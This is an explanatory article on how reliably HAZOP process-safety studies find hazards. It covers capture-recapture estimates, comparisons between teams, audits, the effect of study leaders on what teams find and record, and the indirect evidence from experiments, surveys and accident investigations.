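Even with identical designs and perfect matching, capture-recapture is biased because its formula treats every hazard as equally easy to find. This matters a great deal for HAZOP studies, where any competent team will ask about an overfilled tank but few will ask whether the spring in a one-way valve is too strong, as in Crawley's refrigeration system.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. Fifty are easy, and each team has a 0.9 chance of finding any one of them. The other fifty are hard, and the chance is only 0.2. The teams work independently and are equally good. On average:

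| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Found by both teams | 40.5 | 2 | 42.5 |
| Missed by both teams | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 |

The formula gives 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71 hazards in total. The teams have found 67.5 between them, so they would conclude that three or four remain, when 32.5 actually do, nearly all of them hard. Each team would also put its own efficiency at 77 per cent instead of the true 55.

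The estimate goes wrong because both teams find the same easy hazards, and the resulting large overlap makes them look thorough. Caseley and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20 of the same hazards and no others. The formula gives a total of 30, which implies that the first team found every hazard. That could be correct, or the second team could have done a cursory job and found only the obvious hazards.

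The formula can also give an estimate that is too high, which happens when the teams have opposite strengths. Take the same 100 hazards, but suppose that the fifty that are easy for one team are hard for the other, perhaps because one team is mostly chemists and the other mostly instrument engineers. Each team still finds 55, but they now share only 18, and the formula gives 168. Two HAZOP teams usually have similar training, use the same guide words and read the same drawings, so it seems much more likely that they will have the same strengths and the estimate will be too low. If a detail is missing from the drawings, both teams will probably miss it, and comparing their findings will not reveal it.

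For this reason, the estimate from two HAZOP studies is better read as a rough minimum. If it is well above the number found, as it was halfway through the defence project, it is a useful warning, provided that the designs match. If it is close to the number found, it mainly shows that the teams think alike.

### Teams that studied like plants

When a company runs the same process at several sites, each site has its own HAZOP study, which is close to repeating an experiment. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared the studies for two such processes and found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study.

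A rough calculation from this suggests that each site missed more than a third of the hazards. Suppose three sites each have the same chance p of recognising any given hazard. The chance that all three recognise it, p³, equals the chance that exactly one does, 3p(1 − p)², when p is about 0.63. With five sites, the figure is 0.60. The assumption of equal chances is as doubtful here as it was for capture-recapture, and Schmidt and Herbig point out that supposedly identical plants rarely are, so some of the hazards that only one site recorded may exist only there. They also list differences in method and in how teams judge likelihood and consequences. They think HAZOP studies were never objective, and that the method's value is in the discipline it imposes and in how it documents the team's subjective judgement.

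The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads and audits HAZOP studies, reports much better agreement. At several sites it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If each team had found 100 major scenarios, they would have shared 95 and found 105 between them. The capture-recapture estimate of the total would be 105.3, leaving almost none unfound.

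This result is too good to accept as it stands. The consultancy sells HAZOP studies, and its account omits the number of sites, the number of scenarios and how it matched them. The bias towards easy hazards also applies in full. But the comparison has an advantage over the study of sister plants because both teams examined the same unit, so a hazard on one list was there for the other team to find. The teams were also chosen for their expertise, while the sites in Schmidt and Herbig's comparison presumably used whoever was available. Both results may be roughly right for the teams they describe.

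In the same account, the Process Improvement Institute says that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen outside routine operation, for example during start-up, shutdown or maintenance with the plant running, and that more than 80 per cent of the thousands of studies it has audited do not cover these periods properly. Two teams that both skipped these periods could agree on every scenario in normal running and still miss most of the ways a major accident could happen. Comparing their worksheets would not reveal the gap, because neither worksheet would include hazards from those periods.

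A larger European exercise, the ASSURANCE project, gave results somewhere between these. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, some using HAZOP and others using checklists or working backwards from possible releases. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. This fits Suokas's finding that analysts agree more about hazards than about their causes. The agreement is also partly a matter of definition, since the list of important events could not include one that all seven teams overlooked.

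*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) explains that if different teams get very different numerical risk estimates, the method can't be accurate, but if they get the same estimate, they may still all be wrong. Similarly, teams that list the same hazards may all have missed others. When two lists for the same system differ, somebody missed a hazard or included one that isn't real, and a company can find out which. This makes comparison useful even where it can't measure completeness. *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants* (Downes, 2008) reports substantial benefits from such comparisons at the chemical company FMC, which operates several sets of sister plants.

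### Auditing how the team worked

Most plants have no sister plant to compare with, and most studies are not repeated by a second team, but a company can nearly always check whether the team worked properly. Veikko Rouhiainen, who worked with Suokas in Finland, developed a checklist for this called QUASA (Quality Assessment of Safety Analysis). An early version appears in Suokas and Rouhiainen's *Quality control in safety and risk analyses*, which treats documentation, coverage of hazards and accuracy about consequences as parts of an analysis's quality.

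Rouhiainen (1990) tested his checklist in two ways in *The quality assessment of safety analysis*. He had several assessors apply it independently to the same safety analysis to see whether they agreed. He also collected accident descriptions and critical incidents from the activity that the analysis covered, to judge whether the checklist had uncovered the important deficiencies. He concluded that it could reveal deficiencies in an analysis, but offered the work only as a basis for more research. In *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis* (1993), he used QUASA and operating experience to evaluate four safety analyses, and identified typical problems in how people carry them out. Four is a small sample, but few other audit methods have been tested at all against what later went wrong.

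For the tank study, an auditor could check that the drawings were current, that someone from operations attended, that the team covered every node, and that it considered unloading and maintenance as well as normal running. If the scribe kept a full record, the auditor could also look for missing combinations of guide word and property. Any gap would be a good reason to reopen the study, and the auditor could find it without knowing the true number of hazards. An auditor can also notice that a team never studied start-up even if every other team skipped it too, which a comparison between teams would miss. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, similarly says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

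Audits are weaker at judging how well the team examined the parts it did cover. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists ten common failings in process hazard analyses. Half of them concern documents or follow-up, such as missing records of changes to the plant or actions that nobody completed, and an auditor can find these at a desk. The list also includes "poor hazard identification", but to spot it an auditor has to think of a hazard that the team did not, which means repeating part of the study.

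Later audit tools are more elaborate but have the same limit. *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality*, by Lathrop, Dikmen and colleagues, describes the Risk Analysis Quality Test, which has 76 questions about whether an analysis meets particular quality standards. Rae and colleagues sort the known flaws of numerical risk assessments into levels, and an assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws below it. Both tools can expose a bad analysis. An analysis that passes is more trustworthy because it has avoided the listed mistakes, but nobody can convert a pass into a percentage of hazards found.

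The consultant's study of the tank could easily pass such an audit. He would have marked up every drawing, covered every guide word and collected every signature. The attendance sheet would list the operator who knew that drivers run the pump by hand, but an auditor could not tell from the file that nobody had asked her about it.

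## How can a leader's skill change what a study finds?

A hazard can drop out of a HAZOP study at many points between the drawing and the final report, and most of these losses leave no record for an auditor to find. In one invented example, operators clean a process vessel with steam before maintenance crews open it. If someone closes the vent while the vessel is still full of steam, the steam condenses as it cools, the pressure inside falls far below atmospheric, and the air outside can crush the vessel. One operator has seen the sides of a similar vessel buckle. A vacuum relief valve, which lets air in when the pressure drops, would solve the problem, but only if the engineer who could fit one learns of the hazard.

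In *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, Turner (2019) analysed hazard workshops in roughly the way a HAZOP team analyses a plant. He broke a generic workshop into 25 steps, from setting the scope to sending out the actions, and listed ways each step could go wrong. He listed 23 such failures for the meetings themselves. The existing safeguards in his table include choosing an experienced and trained facilitator for 17 of these failures, and choosing a capable scribe for another four. By this account, choosing the right people is the main protection, yet the standards and regulators largely leave open who the right people are.

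Turner did a desk-based study and gave no likelihoods because he thought they would depend on the situation. But he notes that a team repeats the core steps hundreds or even thousands of times. A step that goes wrong once in a hundred tries will go wrong about five times in 500.

Companies have chosen their leaders in different ways. In the early 1990s, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sending a questionnaire to all ten and interviewing contacts at seven. They report in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a large majority vetted any leader they hired from outside, and a minority allowed only people on a named list to lead. Only a small minority reported checking their studies by assessing the leader or having an observer sit in. The report gives bands such as "large majority" instead of counts,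 and the researchers picked the companies for variety, so the answers are not industry averages. The researchers also didn't compare what the companies' studies found, so the survey can't show whether vetting helped.

### Before the team meets

According to Primatech, the leader usually prepares the list of nodes before the study. A vessel may appear on one drawing and its steam supply on another. If the nodes follow the product through the plant, the steam connection may belong to none of them. Primatech addresses this by adding "global" nodes for matters that affect several parts of the process, such as a power failure.

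Turner proposes another remedy, which he calls scope stitching. While studying the vessel, the team asks what a fault there could do to the steam system and what a fault in the steam system could do to the vessel. It asks both questions again when it reaches the steam system. Covering the boundary twice takes more time but makes a gap there less likely.

A leader who accepts a vague scope can also miss a hazard. In *Is HAZOP Worth All the Effort It Takes?*, Whitty and Foord (2009) draw on the many studies they have led as consultants. They write that clients often define the scope with a list of drawings, and the whole team has to sit through an argument about whether utilities such as steam are included. One of their examples is a vessel that may need vacuum protection because people steam it out during maintenance. They very rarely get drawings they can trust for existing plants, and they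 are especially wary of teams who say that every drawing is accurate and that they know where all their drains go.

Even with perfect drawings, the team may miss the hazard by considering only normal production, when nobody steams the vessel. Rushton and colleagues found that some companies studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately while others included them in the study of normal running, and judged some procedures deficient on this point. A leader who asks during preparation how the plant is cleaned may identify the hazard before the first session.

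The schedule matters too. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) lists the causes of failed studies he has met as a consultant in New Zealand, and says that only two are common: too little time, and a poor or missing design review beforehand. Without that review, people spend the HAZOP sessions deciding whether the design works at all instead of looking for ways it could fail. Clients also often tell the leader how many days are available instead of asking how many the study needs. Feltoe advises ranking the systems, studying the important ones properly, and reporting which ones the team did not reach. The study could still leave out the steam system, but the client would know that it had.

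### Second chances

Rushton and colleagues say that HAZOP can in principle cover deviations very completely, but that whether a study achieves this depends "critically on the skill of the leader and team" when they decide what each guide word means. They add that some guide words are catch-alls that are hard to cover fully, and that others are ambiguous for certain equipment. For example, two leaders might both have the catch-all OTHER THAN on their worksheets but interpret it differently. One might take it to mean "the wrong liquid arrives", get a quick no, and move on. The other might ask, "What else do you do with this vessel besides run it?", and the operator would mention steam cleaning.

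A team that misses a scenario under one guide word may catch it under another. Rushton and colleagues call this "two bites of the cherry". The crushed vessel could come up under LESS (pressure too low), AS WELL AS (steam in the vessel with leftover product) and OTHER THAN (cleaning instead of production).

As an invented example, suppose the team has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the scenario under each of three guide words, and that these chances are independent. The team misses it all three times with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and so finds it 87.5 per cent of the time. If the leader skips two of the guide words, the team finds it only 50 per cent of the time.

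Assuming independence overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because the same people are in the room each time. If nobody there knows that steam can collapse a vessel, asking three times is no better than asking once. The table shows how the benefit shrinks as the attempts become more alike. In every row, the team recognises half of all scenarios on a single attempt.

| Assumption | Found with all three guide words | Found with one |
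| --- | --- | --- |
| Every scenario has a 50% chance each time, independently | 87.5% | 50% |
| Half the scenarios have an 80% chance each time, half have 20% | 74% | 50% |
| The team always recognises half the scenarios and never the rest | 50% | 50% |

If a leader recites "less pressure" and then "other than pressure" to the same engineer, the engineer will probably give the same answer twice. The leader can make the second and third chances to find a hazard more useful by changing the question, the person who answers it, or both.

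Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, gives some idea of how often HAZOP teams repeat earlier work. He recorded the time of every worksheet line in a two-day study of an unmanned North Sea platform. Of the 201 HAZOP lines, 45 only referred back to an earlier line and another 26 partly copied one. About a third of the lines therefore repeated something, though some repeats may reflect similar equipment rather than the same scenario coming up again. In these cases the team had already found the hazard, and nobody knows how many hazards it found only at the second or third attempt.

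Rushton and colleagues warn that repetition makes meetings tedious, so people lose interest in suggesting causes and consequences. In the independent case above, three attempts would be better than one unless boredom cut the chance of recognition on each attempt from 50 per cent to below about 21 per cent. Meaningless pairings are still worth skipping, because they add boredom without adding a chance of recognition.

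Whitty and Foord met one company whose list of so-called guide words was eight pages long. They say that long lists put a "straitjacket" on the imagination, partly because people start worrying about which heading an issue belongs under. Their own teams rarely found anything significant under such extra headings, but Whitty and Foord say this is because earlier studies had already found those hazards, so the lack of findings is weak evidence against long lists.

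### Who gets to speak

The operator who saw the vessel buckle has to be in the room. Whitty and Foord insist on including operators ("boiler suits not three piece suits") and recall one company that was horrified at the idea. Feltoe points out that people who are only available on request can answer only the questions that somebody else thinks of. The team will not phone the operator to ask about a vacuum, for example, unless someone already suspects one.

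People in the room may still not share all their ideas, because only one person can speak at a time. While the others wait, they may forget an idea, decide it no longer fits the conversation, or listen so closely that they stop having new ones. Psychologists call this production blocking. A leader can reduce it by pausing before the discussion starts or by asking people for their ideas in turn.

People may also keep quiet because they don't want to disagree. *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, an information sheet from Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, describes groups that agree on a decision to preserve harmony, even though some members privately think it is wrong. It also describes authority bias, the tendency to trust a senior person or an expert regardless of what they say. For example, if the lead engineer says that a vessel is strong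 enough, an operator who once saw one buckle may conclude that it must have been a different kind.

Anchoring has a similar effect on estimates. Primatech defines it as relying too heavily on the first piece of information offered. If someone begins with "a slight vacuum at worst", the team may argue about how slight it would be and never consider a full vacuum. The leader can cause this unintentionally, for example by asking, "Low pressure isn't a problem here, is it?"

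The Department advises leaders to invite dissent and to start the next session with time for ideas that people had overnight. Primatech suggests appointing a devil's advocate. These remedies are plausible and easy to adopt, but psychologists have studied the effects they address mostly in groups other than HAZOP teams. The Department gives no figures on how many hazards HAZOP teams miss because of these effects.

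Whitty and Foord describe a study in which a project manager who had joined only part of the session declared, "this deviation is safe and we should move on!" More junior people there knew that the safeguards were not good enough. The chairman rejected the suggestion politely but firmly, yet the remark still discouraged the junior staff from taking part. To counter this kind of influence, Whitty and Foord have since tried standing between a boss and the staff to block disapproving looks, making the team develop an idea that the boss has just dismissed, and having a quiet word during a break, but they prefer bosses not to come at all.

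Feltoe suggests directing questions to named people, or giving the dominant person a job such as scribing. Scribing would keep that person busy, but it seems risky because it would also let them decide how to word everyone else's contributions. The rest of the team should at least be able to see the screen. The problem is hardest when the dominant person is the leader's own boss. Feltoe says the leader must act whatever the effect on their career, but this is hard, and leaders probably don't always do it. This is a practical reason to use an independent leader, regardless of who drew the design.

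Whitty and Foord have both had to lead studies where more than 25 people expected to take part, and they say such a large group splits into three or four separate conversations. The operator's remark might then reach only the two people beside her. To deal with this, the two leaders return to the record on the screen and ask everyone to agree with it. Anyone who resumes a side conversation has to say what they want changed or share the discussion with the room.

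### When somebody says it can't happen

The operator finally mentions the vacuum, and the designer replies that it can't happen because the vent is always open during steaming. Feltoe thinks that an engineer who answers every deviation like this is in the wrong frame of mind. The designer should first assume that the safeguards have failed, help to work out what would follow, and only then judge how good the safeguards are. Feltoe prepares designers for this by telling the team at the start that the design is presumed perfect and that everyone will now try to break it.

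An appeal to experience can also end the discussion. *Denial, Delusions and Bias*, a conference paper on these attitudes, gives the example "We have operated for twenty years and that's never happened". Such a record is weak evidence of safety, because an accident that happens on average once in a thousand years has about a 98 per cent chance of not happening in any given twenty years. Rushton and colleagues say that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not show that a plant is free of such problems.

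Even a very experienced leader can cut discussion short. CCPS (2018), the process safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a new safety coordinator who sat in on a process hazard analysis led by a process engineer who had led many of the site's earlier ones. His team rejected many scenarios that she thought it should include, arguing that several things would have to fail together, which people in the industry call "double jeopardy". The site had worked this way for years without an objection from any auditor or government inspector. The team also recorded milder consequences than the worst credible ones, because it assumed that certain safeguards would work. When she challenged this, the leader felt insulted.

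CCPS considers the coordinator "almost certainly right", since many scenarios need two or more independent layers of protection and many real accidents involve several failures. The double-jeopardy argument is weak because two unrelated failures need not happen in the same minute, which would be unlikely. A vacuum relief valve could be stuck for months before someone closes the vent too early.

This is one case from a book about safety culture, with no count of the hazards left out, but it shows how experience could make a leader worse. A tired leader might leave out an occasional scenario, but a confident leader with a bad rule leaves out the same kind in every node of every study, and the team learns the rule too.

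In *PHAs*, the magazine article behind AIChE's list of ten common failings, Miller and Lakhani (2025) also criticise double-jeopardy arguments. They suggest that when a team can't agree on the cause of a severe scenario, it should assume the scenario happens and ask what would detect it or limit the damage. Their example is a compressor that vibrates badly enough to cause a leak. A team that stops because nobody can name the cause never discusses vibration sensors and gas detectors.

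The leader should still cut some discussions short. Engineers like solving problems, and Feltoe lists the leader's failure to stop them as a common way to lose time needed for later nodes. The difficulty is that "Let's move on" can usefully end a comparison of relief valve brands or wrongly cut off an operator who is about to explain why the vent was closed.

### Fatigue and speed

If the team discusses the vessel at four in the afternoon, the operator may not bother to explain. According to Feltoe, the first sign of a tired team is that people stop responding. He recommends working from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., with a break after the first hour and a half and then every hour. He also recommends scheduling a five-day study across a weekend. Whitty and Foord warn that a team kept working for weeks can still produce records, which gives "the illusion of progress" while the quality falls.

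The offshore operators in the survey by Rushton and colleagues had no common way of preventing team fatigue. A minority advised a maximum number of hours per session, and only a small minority made one compulsory. Other small minorities advised a limit on sessions per week, left the matter to the leader, or had no control at all. In companies that leave it to the leader, the leader has to notice when the team is tired, even if they have not been trained to do so.

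Turner's 2018 paper reports that the team in the North Sea study completed an average of 17.3 worksheet lines an hour. The first node took over four hours, while the others took less than two on average. The pace also rose in a two-day workshop that used a broader method of hazard identification. Days were long in both, but Turner saw no effect of their length on pace or on the value of the output. He scored the value of the HAZOP's output by giving a full point for a new hazard, a tenth of a point for a cross-reference, and extra for recommended actions. This score stayed fairly steady as the pace rose.

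Turner's data don't rule out an effect of fatigue. Two-day studies can't show what happens in the third week, and Turner says he has too little data to prove or disprove anything. The more basic problem is that he measured what the teams wrote down and could not count what they missed. A team may speed up because it has learned the method, because the later nodes are simpler, or because people have stopped raising difficulties, and all three would look the same on a graph of lines per hour.

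### What reaches the page

Suppose the team finds the hazard and agrees that it is serious, and the scribe writes "low pressure, possible vessel damage". Miller and Lakhani put a similar entry, "potential overpressurization", at the top of their list of failings. That entry could describe a vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure, which they say may bulge but hold, or one at 3.5 times, which they say is almost certain to fail catastrophically.

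A scribe who notices the vagueness can ask, "How low, and what would happen to the vessel?" The question can change the finding as well as the wording. A team that had pictured a slight vacuum now has to work out how far the pressure could fall and whether the vessel could withstand it. Feltoe wants a scribe who understands the discussion, types reasonably quickly and is prepared to slow the meeting down. In his experience a young engineer does this well, though he would rotate the job in a large study. None of these accounts compares the findings of teams with good and bad scribes, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

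Turner notes that a scribe may mishear, type in the wrong column, fall behind or get an equipment number wrong. Because of one wrong digit, an engineer could inspect a vessel that is never steamed. Whitty and Foord regard a projector as essential, partly because people can correct the record if they can see it. They also complain that some recording software has no field for assumptions, so a scribe who relies on it may leave out the assumption that the vent is always open.

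The operator's story about the buckled vessel is especially easy to lose. Miller and Lakhani say that teams routinely discuss past incidents but often fail to record them. When another team reviews the study years later, the operator may have retired, and the team will see a vacuum scenario with no sign that anything like it has happened.

How much of the discussion survives also depends on company policy. Rushton and colleagues found three levels of recording among the offshore operators:

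- A small minority recorded only items that led to an action.
- A minority also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with.
- A minority made an entry for every guide word, even where the team found no hazard.

Another small minority mixed these approaches. The difference would matter if the vessel already had a vacuum relief valve. The team would then recommend nothing, so the lowest level of recording would omit the scenario, and the people who design and review the protective systems could not check their work against it. Rushton and colleagues want fuller records for this reason and because thin ones undermine quality assurance. But a full record can still come from a poor discussion, and they also say that there is no simple correspondence between how much a team records and how effective its study is.

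The record can still go wrong after the team's meeting ends. Turner warns that someone checking it may change a decision without the team's agreement, and that the scribe may send an action to the wrong person. For example, the row about the vessel could be accurate, but its action could go to an engineer who has no authority to buy a valve.

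## Is there evidence that better-led studies find more hazards?

Better-led studies probably find more hazards, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. A direct test would give the same drawings and equally knowledgeable teams to leaders of different skill, then count the real hazards each team found. No such experiment or field study has been found for HAZOP or similar reviews, though a thesis or a company's files could contain one. The available evidence is indirect, and the table sorts it roughly from the strongest design to the weakest.

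| Kind of evidence | What it could show at best | What there is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment that varies the leader of a hazard study and counts findings | How much the leader changes the result | None found |
| Several people or teams analyse the same system | How much results differ between people | A handful of comparisons, none designed to isolate the leader |
| Experiment on facilitators in other meetings | Whether a facilitator improves a group's work | Some, on tasks unlike a search for hazards |
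| Survey of practitioners | What people in the room think matters | Chiefly one, of 35 people |
| Accident investigations | That a study missed a hazard | Many, but they don't compare leaders |

### The most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards

Suokas's experiments come closest to a direct test. He had people analyse the same object independently and counted what each found. Caseley and colleagues, who summarise his results, say that competence and experience can affect an analysis, "although not always as predicted". In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

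This case is limited evidence about leadership. Caseley and colleagues do not name the method or the task. Suokas tested both HAZOP and work safety analysis, which looks for dangers to the people doing a job, so the case could come from either. His measure of reliability applies to individuals as well as teams, so the case may involve practitioners who worked alone and had nobody to lead.

Luck could also produce such a case. Suppose three people analyse the same system and experience makes no difference. The most experienced will find the fewest hazards a third of the time. The chance of this happening at least once in three such experiments is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. If experience helped enough to cut the chance from a third to a fifth, it would still happen at least once in three experiments about half the time. The group sizes are invented, but one such case is unsurprising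 whether or not experience helps. Such a case counts only against the claim that more experience always means more findings.

A low count can also result from good work, since an experienced analyst might merge three entries into one or leave out trivial hazards. As well as counting, Suokas judged the importance of the differences he observed, using the number of remedies the analyses led to and the number of accidents and days of absence. Caseley and colleagues do not report in their summary how the most experienced practitioner did on those measures.

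Experience may have done harm in this case, as it may have for the leader in the CCPS account who had taught his site to dismiss "double jeopardy". But Suokas proposed training analysts as one way to improve analyses, so he evidently did not conclude that skill was irrelevant.

### Well-matched teams still differ

Caseley and colleagues' own comparison of two defence contractors shows how much results can vary when competence and hours are about equal. However, the assessor judged competence from CVs and work histories, without a formal scheme. Halfway through, the first company had listed 12 more hazards than the second, excluding optional extras.

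The first company was at one point 12 hazards ahead, but the second finished one ahead. If the first had employed a famous leader and the second a novice, it would have been natural to credit the leader with the early difference. A single comparison between a good leader and a poor one would therefore prove little unless the difference was very large. Caseley and colleagues expect greater experience to produce better results, but they could not test this because both teams were chosen by the same competition and judged to be of similar standard.

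Hospitals provide a comparison from outside engineering. They use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team maps a process, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), two teams at separate teaching hospitals in one English trust analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports.

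Of the 22 reports that met their criteria, 13 (59 per cent) described types of failure that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The last two concerned a drug prescribed by the wrong route. Because there were so few incidents, the 59 per cent is imprecise, with a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 77 per cent.

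If someone had asked, "What if nobody gives the dose?", the teams would have matched 20 of the 22 incidents (91 per cent). One question can therefore make a large difference, and good leaders ask questions like this. But a HAZOP leader of modest ability would have reached the same question by applying the guide word NO to the dose. A fixed list of prompts might have helped more here than a gifted leader who relied on the team's memory.

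Shebl and colleagues did not set out to compare leaders. Both teams had the same gap, so any difference in how the two meetings were run did not close it. In a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, separate groups applied FMEA to the same process and disagreed about the possible failures and their severity. Differences in how the meetings were run may explain some of that disagreement, but the groups also had different members.

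### Experiments on other kinds of meeting

Researchers have tested the effect of facilitators on meetings in general. *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* describes an experiment with 48 groups that each designed and carried out a coordinated production strategy. Some groups had a human facilitator, some had meeting software, some had both and some had neither. The facilitated groups worked together better and felt more cohesive, but neither the facilitator nor the software had a significant effect on group performance.

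This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that a smoother meeting produces a better result, because the experiment was small. If half of the 48 groups had a facilitator, the experiment would detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, only about 40 per cent of the time.

A supplementary analysis in the same paper is more relevant to HAZOP, where every study has a leader and the question is how good that leader is. In that analysis, the facilitators' effect on their groups, including on the groups' outcomes, depended on how good the facilitators were. So a good facilitator may help even if the average one does not. However, this was a secondary finding, so it deserves less weight than a comparison the experiment was designed to make.

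It is hard to say whether a leader would matter more or less in a HAZOP study than in other group work. A group that carries out its own production plan soon sees whether the plan works, but a HAZOP team gets no such feedback when it misses a hazard, so a leader who notices gaps may contribute more. However, the guide words already provide much of the structure that a facilitator brings to an ordinary meeting. Cohesion can also hinder a hazard study as well as help it, because people in a friendly group may be reluctant to tell the designer that the design is wrong.

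Brainstorming experiments resemble a hazard search in that researchers can count the ideas. Paulus, Nakui and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Task Instructions and Brief Breaks on Brainstorming*, examined whether groups benefit from a facilitator who enforces the rules of brainstorming. Enforcing rules is only a small part of a HAZOP leader's job, though. Brainstorming groups usually put off criticism and need little specialist knowledge, while a HAZOP team has to know the plant and reject scenarios that could not happen, so a facilitator who doubled the number of ideas might mostly add false alarms.

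Counting hazards would also miss a leader's effect on which hazards a team finds. In *Facilitator influence in group support systems*, Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998) describe a paradox in which a facilitator has to influence a group to help it, but that influence changes what the group produces. They doubt that strict impartiality is realistic, since facilitators may bias a group without meaning to or may have agendas of their own. For example, a HAZOP leader who used to be an instrument engineer might spend more time on faulty transmitters and less on corrosion, so the team's worksheet could be as long as any other team's but omit many corrosion hazards.

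### What practitioners believe

People who attend HAZOP studies have little doubt that the leader matters. In *Rethinking HAZOP Leadership*, Morrison surveyed 35 leaders, scribes and team members from industries including oil and gas, chemicals and distilling. Of those who answered, 66 per cent (23 people, if all 35 did) rated the leader's interpersonal skills as equal in importance to technical competence, and another 26 per cent (nine people) rated them higher.

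The respondents thought that leaders got wider participation when they communicated clearly, listened actively and stayed neutral. They also described disengaged participants and missed opportunities under leaders who lacked these skills. Morrison sorted the answers into themes and calls the findings "indicative rather than definitive".

The sample is only 35 people. The article is an extract from a master's dissertation, published by the business that delivers the degree, and Morrison is a certified HAZOP leader. According to the article, 96 per cent of participants want interpersonal skills included in leader training, a result that favours training providers commercially. No whole number out of 35 gives 96 per cent, so some respondents presumably skipped that question.

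A larger and more independent survey would still not measure how many hazards a study finds. Participants can tell whether a meeting was lively and well run, but not how many hazards everyone in it overlooked. The consultant who let the senior engineer answer every question may have left his teams satisfied, because the sessions finished early and nobody argued. Respondents can also rate only what they notice. They see a leader interrupt an operator, but rarely see whether the leader spent the previous week checking the drawings.

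Some survey answers could still be good evidence. An operator who kept quiet about a hazard because the leader had embarrassed her can say what the study missed. Asking participants which specific hazards they left unspoken, then checking those against the worksheets, would come much closer to counting the hazards missed because of poor leadership. Morrison instead asked for opinions about what makes a study succeed.

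### What accidents can and can't show

Accidents provide firmer evidence that studies miss hazards, but little evidence of why. It is also easy to read too much into them. For example, *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, a conference paper, reports that hazard identification was a contributing cause in 13 per cent of 1,443 incidents, and uses this to argue that the quality of HAZOP studies is vital.

The number comes from a rule that the Minerals Management Service, then the US offshore regulator, proposed in the Federal Register (2009). The Service reviewed incidents in US offshore waters from 2001 to 2007 and linked 185 of them to "Hazards Analysis". This category covers both studies of a whole facility and job hazard analysis, which checks the dangers of a particular task, such as a crane lift. The share of incidents that involved anything like a HAZOP study could therefore be far below 13 per cent.

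The Service was also proposing to make hazards analysis compulsory because its existing rules did not specifically address it. In some of the 185 incidents, the problem may therefore have been that nobody did an analysis, in which case poor study leadership could not have been the cause.

The share also depends heavily on which events the Service counted:

| Events reviewed | Total | Linked to hazards analysis | Share |
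| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected major accidents with a panel report, 2000–2007 | 33 | 19 | 58% |
| Offshore incidents, 2001–2007 | 1,443 | 185 | 13% |
| Spills over 50 barrels not related to weather, 2001–2007 | 60 | 4 | 7% |

Part of the difference may arise because a panel that spends months on one accident is more likely to discover that someone should have foreseen it. The same document contains both high and low figures, so people can cite whichever they want.

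The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants, has produced more detailed cases. Kaszniak (2009), who worked at the Board, drew on its investigations in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* to describe problems that kept these analyses from fully identifying or evaluating hazards. He blames continued misapplication of the methods, more than 30 years after the industry began to use them. A leader can misapply a method, but a company can also cause misapplication by allowing only three days for a study that needs three weeks.

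At a Bayer CropScience pesticide unit in 2008, a vessel exploded during start-up after lengthy maintenance. EHS Today's *CSB*, a news report on the Chemical Safety Board's findings, says that pressure to resume production led the company to start the unit before it had finished checking the equipment and calibrating the computers. The company had also failed to carry out a thorough process hazard analysis, which led to critical omissions, including an overly complex operating procedure. A better study leader might have challenged that procedure, but would probably have had no say in when the unit started.

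The explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, had a similar mixture of causes. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, workers were doing a non-routine job that introduced heat to an offline reboiler, a vessel that boils liquid for a distillation column. The reboiler contained liquid propane and was cut off from its pressure relief device. It burst, killing two workers, and 167 other people reported injuries. The Board found weaknesses in the plant's hazard analysis, management of changes, pre-start-up checks and written procedures. An investigator can show that each of these contributed and still not know how much difference a more skilful leader would have made.

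Even many accidents after badly led studies would not show that better-led studies find more hazards, unless those studies were compared with others. If novices had led half of the studies that missed a fatal hazard, this would be evidence against novices only if they led fewer than half of all studies of similarly dangerous plants. The Board investigates accidents, so it has no reason to examine plants where a poor study did no harm.

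### Leaving out start-up may matter more

Both explosions happened outside routine operation, where the Process Improvement Institute thinks most of the loss occurs. It accepts that studies miss scenarios because of poor leadership, differences in expertise, bad data and personalities. But it calls these limitations "small in comparison" with the failure to study start-up, shutdown and online maintenance, and suggests closing that gap first.

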